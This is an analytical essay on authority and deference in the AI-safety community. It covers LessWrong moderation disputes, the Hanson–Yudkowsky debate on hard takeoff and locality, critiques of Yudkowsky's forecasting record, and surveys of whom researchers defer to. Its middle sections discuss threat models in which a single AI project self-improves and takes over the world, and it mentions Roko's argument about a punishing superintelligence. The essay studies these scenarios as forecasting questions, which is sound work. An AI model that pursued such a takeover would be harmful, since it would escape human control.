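LessWrong had the reader ratings Yudkowsky had hoped for in 1999, but its moderators still sometimes intervened. In July 2010 he deleted a post by Roko, the commenter who had worried about the community's enthusiasm for optimization processes. Roko had suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Yudkowsky explained years later that he had not believed the argument but had feared that some version of it might do harm. Roko responded to the deletion by removing his other posts and leaving.

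Discussion continued after the deletion. That December, a member protested in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, asking whether a moderator's threat to ban anyone who repeatedly posted things he considered dangerous was blackmail. The post compared the threat to seat-belt fines and record companies' piracy lawsuits. Other members thought censoring strange ideas made the community look paranoid and might harm its cause more than the ideas themselves would. Roko's argument eventually became far better known than it would have been if Yudkowsky had left it alone.

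Members knew they disagreed with Yudkowsky about deleting the post, but they could not easily judge whether he was right about the danger, because the evidence was in the post he had removed. Like any moderator who deletes something as dangerous, he was asking everyone who hadn't read it to defer to him.

In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, who had run LessWrong since its relaunch, banned Said Achmiz, a commenter known for bluntly demanding that people explain and justify their claims. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to teach Achmiz to be a good commenter "by my lights". Achmiz replied that he could just as well say he had spent years trying to teach Habryka to run a forum, and argued that Habryka's policies amounted to a list of permitted opinions. Habryka denied this and said his standards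 were about how people discussed things. But he admitted that he had "the keys to the database and the domain", so in some sense the final decision was always his.

This case differs from Loosemore's in that Habryka published a long explanation after years of warnings, and members argued openly about it. One member who had disagreements with the explanation still supported the moderators' right to decide. It is still hard to separate manner from content, because someone who constantly asks people for evidence is likely to annoy them most when those people have little to offer.

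### Evaporative cooling

In December 2007, just over a year after he banned Loosemore, Yudkowsky published a theory on Overcoming Bias of what happens to a group when its doubters leave. The title, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, refers to a way physicists cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky thought that something similar might explain why cults often become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The first to leave are probably the more sceptical members, who had been restraining the others. Those who remain then argue among themselves, and a position that would have looked extreme before now seems moderate.

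Suppose the ten members of a list put the probability of a hard takeoff at 90%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 15%. Suppose also that members feel out of place and leave when their estimate is more than 25 percentage points below the average.

| Stage | Members | Average | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 65% | The members at 30% and 15% |
| After the first departures | 8 | 76% | The member at 50% |
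| After the second | 7 | 79% | Nobody |

The average has risen by 14 points although nobody has changed their mind. The member at 50% was comfortable at first and left only because others had left before him. An outsider who compared the list's opinion before and after might wrongly conclude that its arguments had become more persuasive or that members were deferring to the founder more.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that moderators should tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified. He accepted that they must exclude trolls and spam, and even well-meaning people who know too little for a technical list. But he was wary of ejecting "articulate trolls", because if a forum has one member famous for disagreeing with everything, someone with a milder objection does not have to be the only dissenter. By this reasoning, he should have hesitated before banning Loosemore, who was articulate.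 He did not discuss the case in the essay, though he admitted that the theory might not have worked well for him in practice.

### The well-kept garden

By April 2009 Yudkowsky was warning of the opposite danger. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, written for the new LessWrong, he argued that good online communities usually die because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins and writes many bad comments. The better members find the discussion less worthwhile and write less or leave, which makes the community less attractive to others like them. Anyone who tries to remove the fool is accused of censorship. Yudkowsky thought people from universities were especially prone to this mistake because they forget how much universities do to keep outsiders away. He had seen communities decline because their moderators doubted themselves too much, and he urged LessWrong's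 readers to downvote bad comments without feeling guilty.

The two essays are compatible, since a forum can lose its doubters through too much moderation and its best writers through too little. They differ mainly on which mistake a moderator should worry about. A founder is badly placed to judge this because he will tend to underrate the intelligence of objections to his own ideas.

SL4 provides a little evidence against relying on strict rules. When a LessWrong member praised SL4's rules and suggested that LessWrong owed its high standards to them, another member replied that discussion on SL4 had been significantly worse, though he admitted this was only a general impression. The two forums also differed in many ways besides moderation, since LessWrong had votes, more members and several years of earlier discussion to build on.

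### What the data would have to show

To find out which process was at work on SL4, a researcher would need to know who left, what they believed and how good their messages were. Showing that doubters left more often is not enough. On a hypothetical list of 60 people, 20 doubt the founder's main claim and 40 accept it. Half of the doubters and a quarter of the others write bad messages. Over a year, 60% of the bad writers and 10% of the good ones leave or are banned, whatever they believe. The list would lose 35% of its doubters and 22.5% of the others, even though the rates depended only on message quality.

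- Of the 20 doubters, 6 bad writers and 1 good one go, a loss of 35%.
- Of the 40 others, 6 bad writers and 3 good ones go, a loss of about 23%.

The doubters have left at a higher rate, even though nobody left because of their views. Doubters have fallen from 33% of the list to 30%, which has moved the average view slightly toward the founder's. If good writers who doubted the founder left much more often than good writers who agreed with him, that would be better evidence that the forum was losing people for their views.

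Someone would therefore have to judge the quality of the messages, preferably without knowing who wrote them or what the founder thought. Members who shared Yudkowsky's views might have rated Loosemore's messages as worse than they were, and members who disliked Yudkowsky might have rated them as better.

The timing of departures would help too. If the garden theory is right, good writers should leave after long stretches of bad discussion, and some should return or post more once a disruptive member has gone. If a ban frightens or disgusts people, members who had disagreed with the founder should post less soon afterwards, even if they took no part in the dispute. The SL4 archive has dates and names, so a researcher could count each member's messages in the months before and after August 2006 and compare them with that member's activity on Goertzel's lists and Overcoming Bias. A critic who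 made the same objections elsewhere had probably not lost interest in the subject. The researcher would have to ask members who fell silent everywhere why they stopped posting.

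## Disagreement between two founders: Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias

Yudkowsky could ban Loosemore from SL4, but he had no such power over Robin Hanson. In late 2008 they argued about hard takeoff for a month on Overcoming Bias, which Hanson had founded and where the two of them wrote most of the posts. Neither could silence the other or settle the question by rank. Hanson had also been criticising Yudkowsky's reasoning for ten years, starting when Yudkowsky was an ordinary member of the Extropians list.

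### Hanson's method in 1998

In September 1998 Hanson had enough standing to bring Vinge into a discussion of the Singularity, and he forwarded Vinge's replies to the Extropians list. But he did not defer to Vinge, and he complained on the list when Vinge made dramatic forecasts without defending them.

He treated Yudkowsky's forecast in the same way. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) includes his analysis of "Staring into the Singularity", which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Yudkowsky had imagined computers as intelligent as people doing the research that makes computers faster. They take two years to double their speed. Since they then think twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. All the doublings together take

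2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

so after four years their speed is infinite.

Hanson argued that if more thinking produced proportionally faster progress, computers should have improved faster as more people worked on them. But the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the rate of improvement. He believed the same was true of the number of hardware researchers, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that hiring twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

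Suppose we change Yudkowsky's model slightly, so that each doubling of computer speed takes r times as much thinking as the one before. Since the computers think twice as fast after each doubling, the next doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last.

| r | Time for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months… | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years, 18 months, 13.5 months… | Infinite speed after 8 years |
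| 2 | 2 years every time | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years… | Growth slows down |

Yudkowsky's story assumed that r was 1. If the industry needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress, r was greater than 1, and there might be no explosion.

Yudkowsky answered within three hours. He said the passage was an illustration, not a plausible scenario, partly because it left out improvements in the quality of thought, which he expected to make the real process faster. He did not discuss Hanson's historical evidence. He relied on the engineer Eric Drexler's expertise for nanotechnology and his own for AI, and wrote that he believed in the Singularity "because I, personally, think I can do it".

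Another member, Damien Sullivan, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could not see why handing more of the work to computers would make growth explosive instead of exponential.

Yudkowsky also posted a parody of the King James Bible in which the Singularity appears to each man in terms of his own profession. Hanson the economist expects it to arrive "at a rapid but knowable pace", while Yudkowsky considers intelligence the source of all power. Each trusts his own field most, and they are still debating at the end. The parody would have been quite a good summary of the 2008 debate.

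### What each man expected

In "Setting the Stage", a post reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that they both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single AI, written by programmers, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

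Hanson expected rapid change. He saw history as long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern continued, the next jump would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in a week to a month. He put the chance that the pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half. He thought the most likely cause of the next jump was software copies of human brains, which he estimated were two to six decades away.

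Hanson also expected many firms to share in the gains. The pioneers of farming and industry had been much less dominant than those of earlier jumps, and he attributed this mainly to how easily information leaked. Firms copy one another, use common standards and buy from one another, so it is hard for any of them to get far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought this record was a poor guide because all the recent part of it was the work of human brains, which had stayed much the same while people improved their tools and methods. An AI able to redesign itself would be improving the system that made the improvements. He thought it would make no progress until it reached some level of ability, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, but would then improve rapidly toward the limits of its hardware. One project could then get ahead of the rest of the world.

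Hanson calculated that an AI would need about sixty doublings to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. To do this in a week, it would have to double about every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work before the threshold, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude (roughly 7 to 20 doublings) before the AI mastered nanotechnology. He also said a two-year takeoff would still fit his argument. At that pace, an AI would double every five to sixteen weeks, which is no faster than Hanson expected the whole economy to grow. With a takeoff that slow, they disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen inside one project.

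### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked readers what would persuade them to invest.

The next day Hanson offered a real example, Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have understood a coming technology so early, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team with an AI should do any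 better.

Yudkowsky answered directly two weeks later. He agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to take over the world, and explained why using k, a number borrowed from nuclear physics. Here it means roughly how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. A reaction keeps growing if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Engelbart's tools made it easier to edit text, but most of the work of writing is thinking of something to say. So a tool that seemed to make people 20% more productive might make them only 2% better at inventing the next tool.

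A company also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces 1% of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought an AI would be different because it could take over more and more of the thinking that the outside world had been doing.

This was a good answer to the question about Engelbart, but it shifted the disagreement to whether an AI could escape his problem, which would require it to supply those thousands of small insights itself or do without them. Yudkowsky believed that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that a few deep insights would provide most of it. Hanson thought minds depended more on content, the huge store of particular things they know, which many developers could build up and share. He calculated that even twenty architectural insights, each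 doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply its power only about a million times (2²⁰), which he considered nowhere near enough.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet far more capable. Hanson said he did not see how this showed that improvements would keep coming easily. Years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

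### Where they talked past each other

Some of the disagreement was about words. On 16 November Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and connected them to whether an innovation would be "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that an AI could be more powerful than everyone else and still be Friendly in his sense, and wondered whether Hanson even knew his positions. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and suggested several more, many of which Hanson added. Each had accepted points from the other within a single comment thread, but Hanson had accepted Yudkowsky's meaning of "unfriendly" without accepting his forecast.

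Hanson and Yudkowsky had less success with "Total Tech Wars", Hanson's post warning that people can turn any new technology into a war by expecting their rivals to treat it as one. Yudkowsky replied that this was true only of technologies in a middle range, between those where nobody can get far ahead even without sharing and those where a single discovery gives someone the option of taking over no matter how much people have shared. He put AI in the last group, and Hanson asked for an argument for putting it there.

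Yudkowsky insisted that he did not want programmers to impose their own values on an AI, and complained that he had said so repeatedly. Hanson answered that many people would still see an attempt to build an AI that could take over the world as an act of war. Both points were sound but addressed different questions, since a government could believe that a project's aims were fair and still feel threatened by a machine it did not control.

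They also disagreed about whom to trust. Hanson preferred ideas that economists had tested for decades, and told Yudkowsky that specialists in economic growth were best placed to judge his model. Yudkowsky replied that they had experience only with humans. He compared his own equation for researchers who run on computers with Hanson's paper on growth and machine intelligence, and said most economists would probably reject both. This was a fair reply, since Hanson was also applying familiar methods to a situation nobody had observed.

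Hanson then proposed consulting Garrett Jones, a colleague who studied intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was interested but asked whether the two had already discussed the issue, which he said was why he would not offer a friend of his own as a neutral judge. Hanson said that Jones had read and liked his paper but had not talked with him about Yudkowsky's ideas, and offered to email Jones's response to one of Yudkowsky's posts. Yudkowsky was content with that. Two years earlier, by Loosemore's account, Yudkowsky had banned him soon after Loosemore proposed an outside expert.

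### How it ended

On 7 December Hanson published "Wrapping Up", saying the discussion had taken more time than he had available. He identified the main disagreement as locality, or whether one project could leave the others behind. He also asked what Yudkowsky knew that the rest of the world did not, and why Yudkowsky could not tell them.

Yudkowsky replied the next day in "True Sources of Disagreement". He had exhausted himself on a walk trying to work out why he believed a few large insights would be enough. He thought Hanson treated future minds as black boxes, much like people but cheaper, and never asked what would happen if someone opened the box and made the mind larger or a million times faster. He could not make himself believe in the future Hanson described, and he was as tired of the conversation as Hanson was.

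On 10 December Hanson wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, but that "there's just not much there". The next day Yudkowsky published a list of his positions without the reasons for them, though he said doing so went "tremendously against my grain".

| Who | What he conceded |
|---|---|
| Hanson | If one group made the last breakthrough in copying brains when computers were already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth and perhaps a military advantage |
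| Yudkowsky | Engelbart could not have outrun the world, nanotechnology might develop gradually across many countries, and a takeoff could last two years |

In these closing posts, neither man gave a new probability for the main question. But Hanson had repeatedly pressed Yudkowsky for a definite statement and, when none came, had written out Yudkowsky's argument himself. By the end, readers had a list of claims they could check against later events, which a less prominent critic might not have obtained.

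### What readers made of it

The book reprints only the two men's comments, but readers' comments are still online. Under Yudkowsky's post about Engelbart, one reader argued that the world had in effect built the UberTool, because nobody could design a chip with two billion transistors without using existing chips. Another wrote that "the 'foom' is now" and that it involved all of society. Yudkowsky replied that the question was whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could outrun human society.

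Several readers commented on Yudkowsky himself. One advised him to write something clearer and shorter. Another was angry that he seemed to consider the combined intelligence of everyone else on the blog negligible compared to his own. A third suggested that his greatest contribution might be to inspire others to build AI. One defender explained in his own words why programming an AI without understanding intelligence would be dangerous, which looks more like agreement with an argument than deference.

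Hanson's readers did not simply follow him either. In a later discussion on his blog, one reader doubted that economists' growth models fit the evidence very well, but added that this did not entitle Yudkowsky to make things up.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, where the audience voted before and after. According to a commenter on *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011*, Hanson went from five votes behind to one ahead, but 20 people who voted the first time did not vote again. If 13 of those 20 had supported Yudkowsky and 7 Hanson, the margin would have shifted by six votes without anyone changing their mind.

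When the debate became an e-book, a blogger at Econlib, an economics site, sided with Hanson, assuming superintelligence was possible, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a response to a later post of Hanson's, is by someone who had long been in what he calls the "Eliezer AI-risk camp". Both writers gave reasons, but each took the side one would have guessed from his background. They may have deferred to the people around them, or chosen their company because they already found its arguments convincing.

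### After the move to LessWrong

In 2008, anyone following Yudkowsky's argument on Overcoming Bias was almost bound to come across Hanson's. This changed in 2009, when Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong and Hanson stayed. LessWrong readers could still find the debate. When members later republished Yudkowsky's old posts one by one, they included Hanson's "Wrapping Up" just before *[SEQ RERUN] True Sources of Disagreement*. But the series focused on Yudkowsky's writing, with Hanson in a secondary role as someone who disagreed with him.

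A reader who began with LessWrong would therefore learn Yudkowsky's terms first and meet Hanson's objections later, if at all. Hanson later told AI Impacts that people worried about AI risk did not engage enough with their critics. As one of those critics, he was not neutral, and Yudkowsky's own institute had published Hanson's side of the debate in full. Nobody seems to have measured whether LessWrong readers became more confident in a hard takeoff after the split.

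### The evidence to December 2026

Neither man foresaw how AI would develop, and some of their more specific claims are now fairly easy to judge.

| Claim in 2008 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Hanson: copies of human brains would probably come before AI that programmers design | Language models came first, and nobody has copied a human brain into software |
| Hanson: no single program would pass for human in conversation until long after software as a whole was much smarter than people | Single language models now converse very much as people do |
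| Hanson: developers would share standards and content | Most leading models use versions of a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and train on overlapping collections of text |
| Yudkowsky: a well-designed mind would need little data and few teachers | Leading models train on trillions of words |
| Yudkowsky: intelligence is mostly architecture and deep insight | Much of the progress came from using more data and more computing power, though new methods helped |
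| Yudkowsky: AI must be able to learn, and storing facts by hand will not work | Systems that learn overtook Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge by hand that Hanson had admired |

Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that this kind of AI improved faster and earlier than he had suggested to Hanson. Hanson's first error came partly from deference, because he had accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success was many decades away.

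The record so far favours Hanson on locality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the best available, and none is far ahead of the others. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about three months behind the best closed ones. This short gap fits the leaks and copying that Hanson expected.

But comparisons of public models leave out any that companies keep private, so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead the leader is or whether its closest rivals have similar unreleased models.

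AI has also begun to speed up AI research, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. If progress became much faster, a short lead in time could become a large lead in ability. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rivals, and the ability of the best models doubles every four months. Its models are then about 1.7 times as capable as its rivals' models. With the same three-month lead, the ratio would be about 20 if the doubling time fell to three weeks, and about 8,000 if it fell to one week. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008, when he warned that races become less stable as technology improves itself faster. Hanson could reply that rivals would also be using AI and might copy faster.

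The question is not settled because Hanson and Yudkowsky were mainly predicting what happens once AI can do the research without people. Yudkowsky expected little self-improvement before that point, so years of close competition leading up to it do not refute him, although they do count against his picture of an AI that goes unnoticed until it is too late. The recent speedup does not refute Hanson either, because he expected growth to accelerate sharply and some of the speedup comes from companies spending far more on chips and researchers.

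The value of r, the extra thinking that each further improvement takes, is still unknown. Better evidence would come from a period in which AI did most of the research at several companies while their spending grew at a steady rate. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if the leader's advantage in ability kept growing, and Hanson's would if rivals kept up. Outsiders could tell which was happening only if the companies disclosed how capable their unreleased models were.

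## How today's alignment community defers and corrects itself

Yudkowsky published so many dated forecasts that later readers could compare them with events. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, did this in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. That April, Yudkowsky had written an essay saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could hope only to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's essay contained no substantial new argument, but it still alarmed many readers, which suggested to him that they were reacting to who had written it.

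Garfinkel thought some deference was sensible, especially for newcomers, but he objected to how much Yudkowsky received. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel still took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He also noted that Yudkowsky had often warned people against deferring too much.

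### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Garfinkel gave six examples. Five of them concern things Yudkowsky believed about technology or about the strength of an argument.

| Yudkowsky's view | What came of it |
|---|---|
| By 1999: nanotechnology would arrive suddenly, probably by 2010, and someone would almost certainly misuse it | It did not arrive |
| 2001: his institute's team would build an AI that passed human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The institute never built one |
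| 2008: a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power could set off an intelligence explosion | Developers have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data to get as far as they have |
| Early 2010s: the arguments justified roughly even odds of catastrophe | Garfinkel thought they had large gaps, especially the assumption of a sudden takeoff |
| 2016: theorems about consistent choice help to show that advanced AI will be dangerous | Critics replied that the theorems rule out almost no behaviour |

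John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices obey a few consistency rules acts as if maximising the average value of some numerical score. Yudkowsky used results of this kind to argue that capable AIs would pursue goals single-mindedly. But some score fits almost any behaviour, including that of a machine that only twitches, so the theorem alone predicts very little.

Garfinkel's sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but in his essays about that period he mostly explains why he was slow to see that AI might be dangerous, and does not ask why he had expected to build an AI by 2010.

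Only the forecasts about nanotechnology and the institute's own AI have plainly failed. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he last revised the nanotechnology essay. Garfinkel included it because it closely resembles the later forecast about AI and was part of the reason for founding the institute. The 2001 forecast is harder to excuse as youthful speculation, because people were giving the institute money to carry out the plan. That year the institute also announced a programming language called Flare, which it said would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

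Garfinkel overstated the 2008 example. He wrote in his main text that Yudkowsky "suggested" economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude within little more than a week. But in the passage Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky begins by saying that this figure "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end of the process.

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked, and a list of failures alone cannot show that someone is overconfident. A forecaster who makes 40 predictions at 90% confidence should get about four wrong. To judge Yudkowsky fairly, someone would have to collect all his forecasts, including the good ones. In early 2022, for example, he gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave it 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind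 reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by about two to one, which is modest evidence.

### Originality and calibration

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied most forcefully. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident and that many people gave his views too much weight, but he thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. A forecaster is well calibrated if their 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, and it is easy to stay calibrated by saying little. Ngo thought that the rare and valuable skill in a new field is working out which ideas deserve attention, and that anyone who attempts this will have a mixed record.

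He illustrated this with a project whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder who ignores Yudkowsky uses 10%. Another funder assumes he is twice as confident as he should be, cuts his figure to 45%, and gives it 30% of the total weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The second funder values the project about twice as highly. Ngo said that a factor of two would rarely determine whether a grant is made in a field as uncertain as alignment.

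Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave a case where the probabilities matter much more. Someone who wants to prevent human extinction can work on engineered pandemics or on AI. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic saves humanity in only one world out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it does so in one out of two. Halving the estimate of AI risk therefore makes the pandemic work about 5,000 times as valuable.

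Ngo answered that a funder should not adopt one of Yudkowsky's estimates while ignoring his other views. Yudkowsky also believed that most spending on AI safety would accomplish very little, which makes moving the money less attractive. Ngo's point about consistency is good, but Shah's example shows why calibration matters most for extreme claims. When a person says 99.99%, the decision depends on the remaining 0.01%, and slight overconfidence can make that remainder hundreds of times too small.

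Ngo offered another piece of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) had moved strongly toward his views over the previous decade. This shift supports him if people examined the arguments themselves, but if they deferred to respected people around them, it is the kind of cascade in which later agreement adds no information.

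Garfinkel soon published second thoughts. He said he had not supported his central claim about how much weight to give Yudkowsky, because he had listed the failures without weighing them against the reasons to trust a pioneer. He also said he would have qualified or dropped the example about consistent choice. He explained that he had picked the examples because of an impression he formed while reading old mailing lists and papers, that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He had wanted to say so but realised he could not defend the claim without a much fuller search.

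Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky tended toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and added that being first with an idea is not always a reason for trust, since one way to be early is to become confident before the evidence justifies it. But he publicly changed or qualified several of his own claims within a short time and said what had prompted him. Few participants in the older disputes left such a clear record of revising their views.

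### Surveys and interviews

Garfinkel was relying on his impression that people deferred to Yudkowsky. A few months later, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the many people who could say when they expected human-level AI had worked it out for themselves. Clarke worried that they might be treating one another's dates as independent evidence when all the dates came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

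Clarke then asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on this question. In October 2022, 91 people responded (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). The two most common answers were the respondents' own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had written a report forecasting AI from the amount of computation in the brain. Both came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Yudkowsky was in a middle group with Christiano, Karnofsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Counting first choices more heavily did not change the results much.

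On this question, Yudkowsky was one of several authorities in this sample, and not the main one. The survey cannot show how much the respondents deferred, because it asked only for names. The respondents were volunteers and may not have been typical. Clarke also admitted that nobody knows exactly how much checking turns a borrowed view into one's own, so two people with equally borrowed views could have answered differently. A commenter suggested that the question was really whom people *claim* to defer to, since they might enjoy saying that they relied on themselves. Another reader said that even a view that felt independent was strongly affected by the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given.

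A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose n people estimate a date, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 91 people and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about nine, close to Clarke's guess of ten. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes to two. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but even a weak one is enough to make a crowd much less informative than it looks.

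Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), and asked them not to defer to other people's opinions. When he asked what mistakes the community had made, nine said it relied too much on the abstract arguments in Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Eight called it too insular. Four said that too few people thought for themselves, and one of them, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship".

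These numbers are small, and the question invited complaints. McLean also warned that if four people raised a point, the other thirteen did not necessarily disagree, since he did not cover every topic with everyone. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* thought the group leaned toward people at AI companies, Open Philanthropy and organisations it funded. Still, if more than half of such a group brought up the same two writers unprompted, those writers had kept a good deal of idea authority, even though the interviewees were objecting to their arguments.

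Academics studying the community from outside focused more on how it sustains itself. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, examines web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It describes how a student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, take career advice from the same community, join an AI company and then read safety research on the same forums. Its thesis is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

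People could come to share assumptions this way without deferring to anyone in particular. But we can't tell how many would have held different views if they had entered the field another way, because students who already worry about AI are more likely to join the club, just as people who expected a hard takeoff were probably more likely to join SL4.

The study also mentions a natural experiment. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, put large sums into the community and dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Concern about existential risk from AI spread further in the following months. ChatGPT's public release at almost the same time confounds the comparison, but the continued spread is still some evidence against the idea that people held these views mainly because a funder paid them to.

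### Who holds authority now

On SL4, one man wrote the main plan, ran the list and worked for the institute meant to carry it out. Today different organisations hold these kinds of power. AI companies have the most capable models and decide who may examine them. Funders decide which researchers can work full-time. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, often with access that the companies grant, and forecasters give others dates to plan around.

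Many of the people are the same, however. Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute as an outsider in 2012, later led Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Christiano ran an alignment team at OpenAI, where Kokotajlo also worked before leaving to start the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. So three of the four people in the middle of Clarke's survey have worked for an AI company. Authority has moved toward institutions partly because people who already had others' trust went to work in them.

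Five of McLean's interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, although concern about safety had helped motivate all three. Three interviewees thought the community was too close to the companies. They worried about researchers with a stake in their employer's success, and about contracts that limit what employees can say, in some cases after they leave.

The companies' authority is also harder to check than a founder's was. An SL4 member could read *Creating Friendly AI* and point out that it left its key words undefined. When Anthropic reports that an internal model can now solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, a reader with no access to the model must either trust the report or withhold judgment. Goertzel was in a similar position when Yudkowsky told him that the real argument was in an unpublished theory. The companies, however,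 have models that they can let outsiders test.

Much of the field grew up outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this let researchers avoid academia's baggage but perhaps also made them lose some of its strengths. Two of McLean's interviewees wanted more contact with academics, because researchers often publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum without the peer review that journals require. Publishing this way is faster and lets anyone comment, but commenters usually choose to read authors they have heard of.

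### The four steps of correcting a mistake

A group corrects a mistake in four steps. Someone notices the mistake and reports it where the people who rely on the claim can see it. Those people then accept the correction by changing their stated view, and act on it by changing what they do. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the group corrects only about 41% of its mistakes.

Deference can interfere at any step in correcting a mistake. A member who trusts the founder may not look for a mistake, or may find one and assume the founder has already thought of it. A founder may reject a clear report of a mistake, as Yudkowsky rejected Bostrom's in 1998. People can also change what they do for other reasons and never settle whether the critic was right, as may have happened with MIRI's later support for regulation. These steps can be hard to tell apart from outside because organisations announce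 new plans more often than they explain which objection persuaded them.

### A pioneer retracts his evidence

The best recent example comes from research on how to look inside a neural network. A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which computes a number that later neurons use. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They found a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a car detector that seemed to spread its signal across neurons for dogs.

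Researchers explained this by superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. If so, you can learn little from a single neuron and first have to separate the concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to do this, and studied its output instead of the original neurons.

In October 2026, Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread this evidence. The network never used the combination of dog neurons to recover the hidden car, and he knew of nobody who had published a second example with the right form. When he retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, whereas he and Olah had found almost no such neurons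 in the original.

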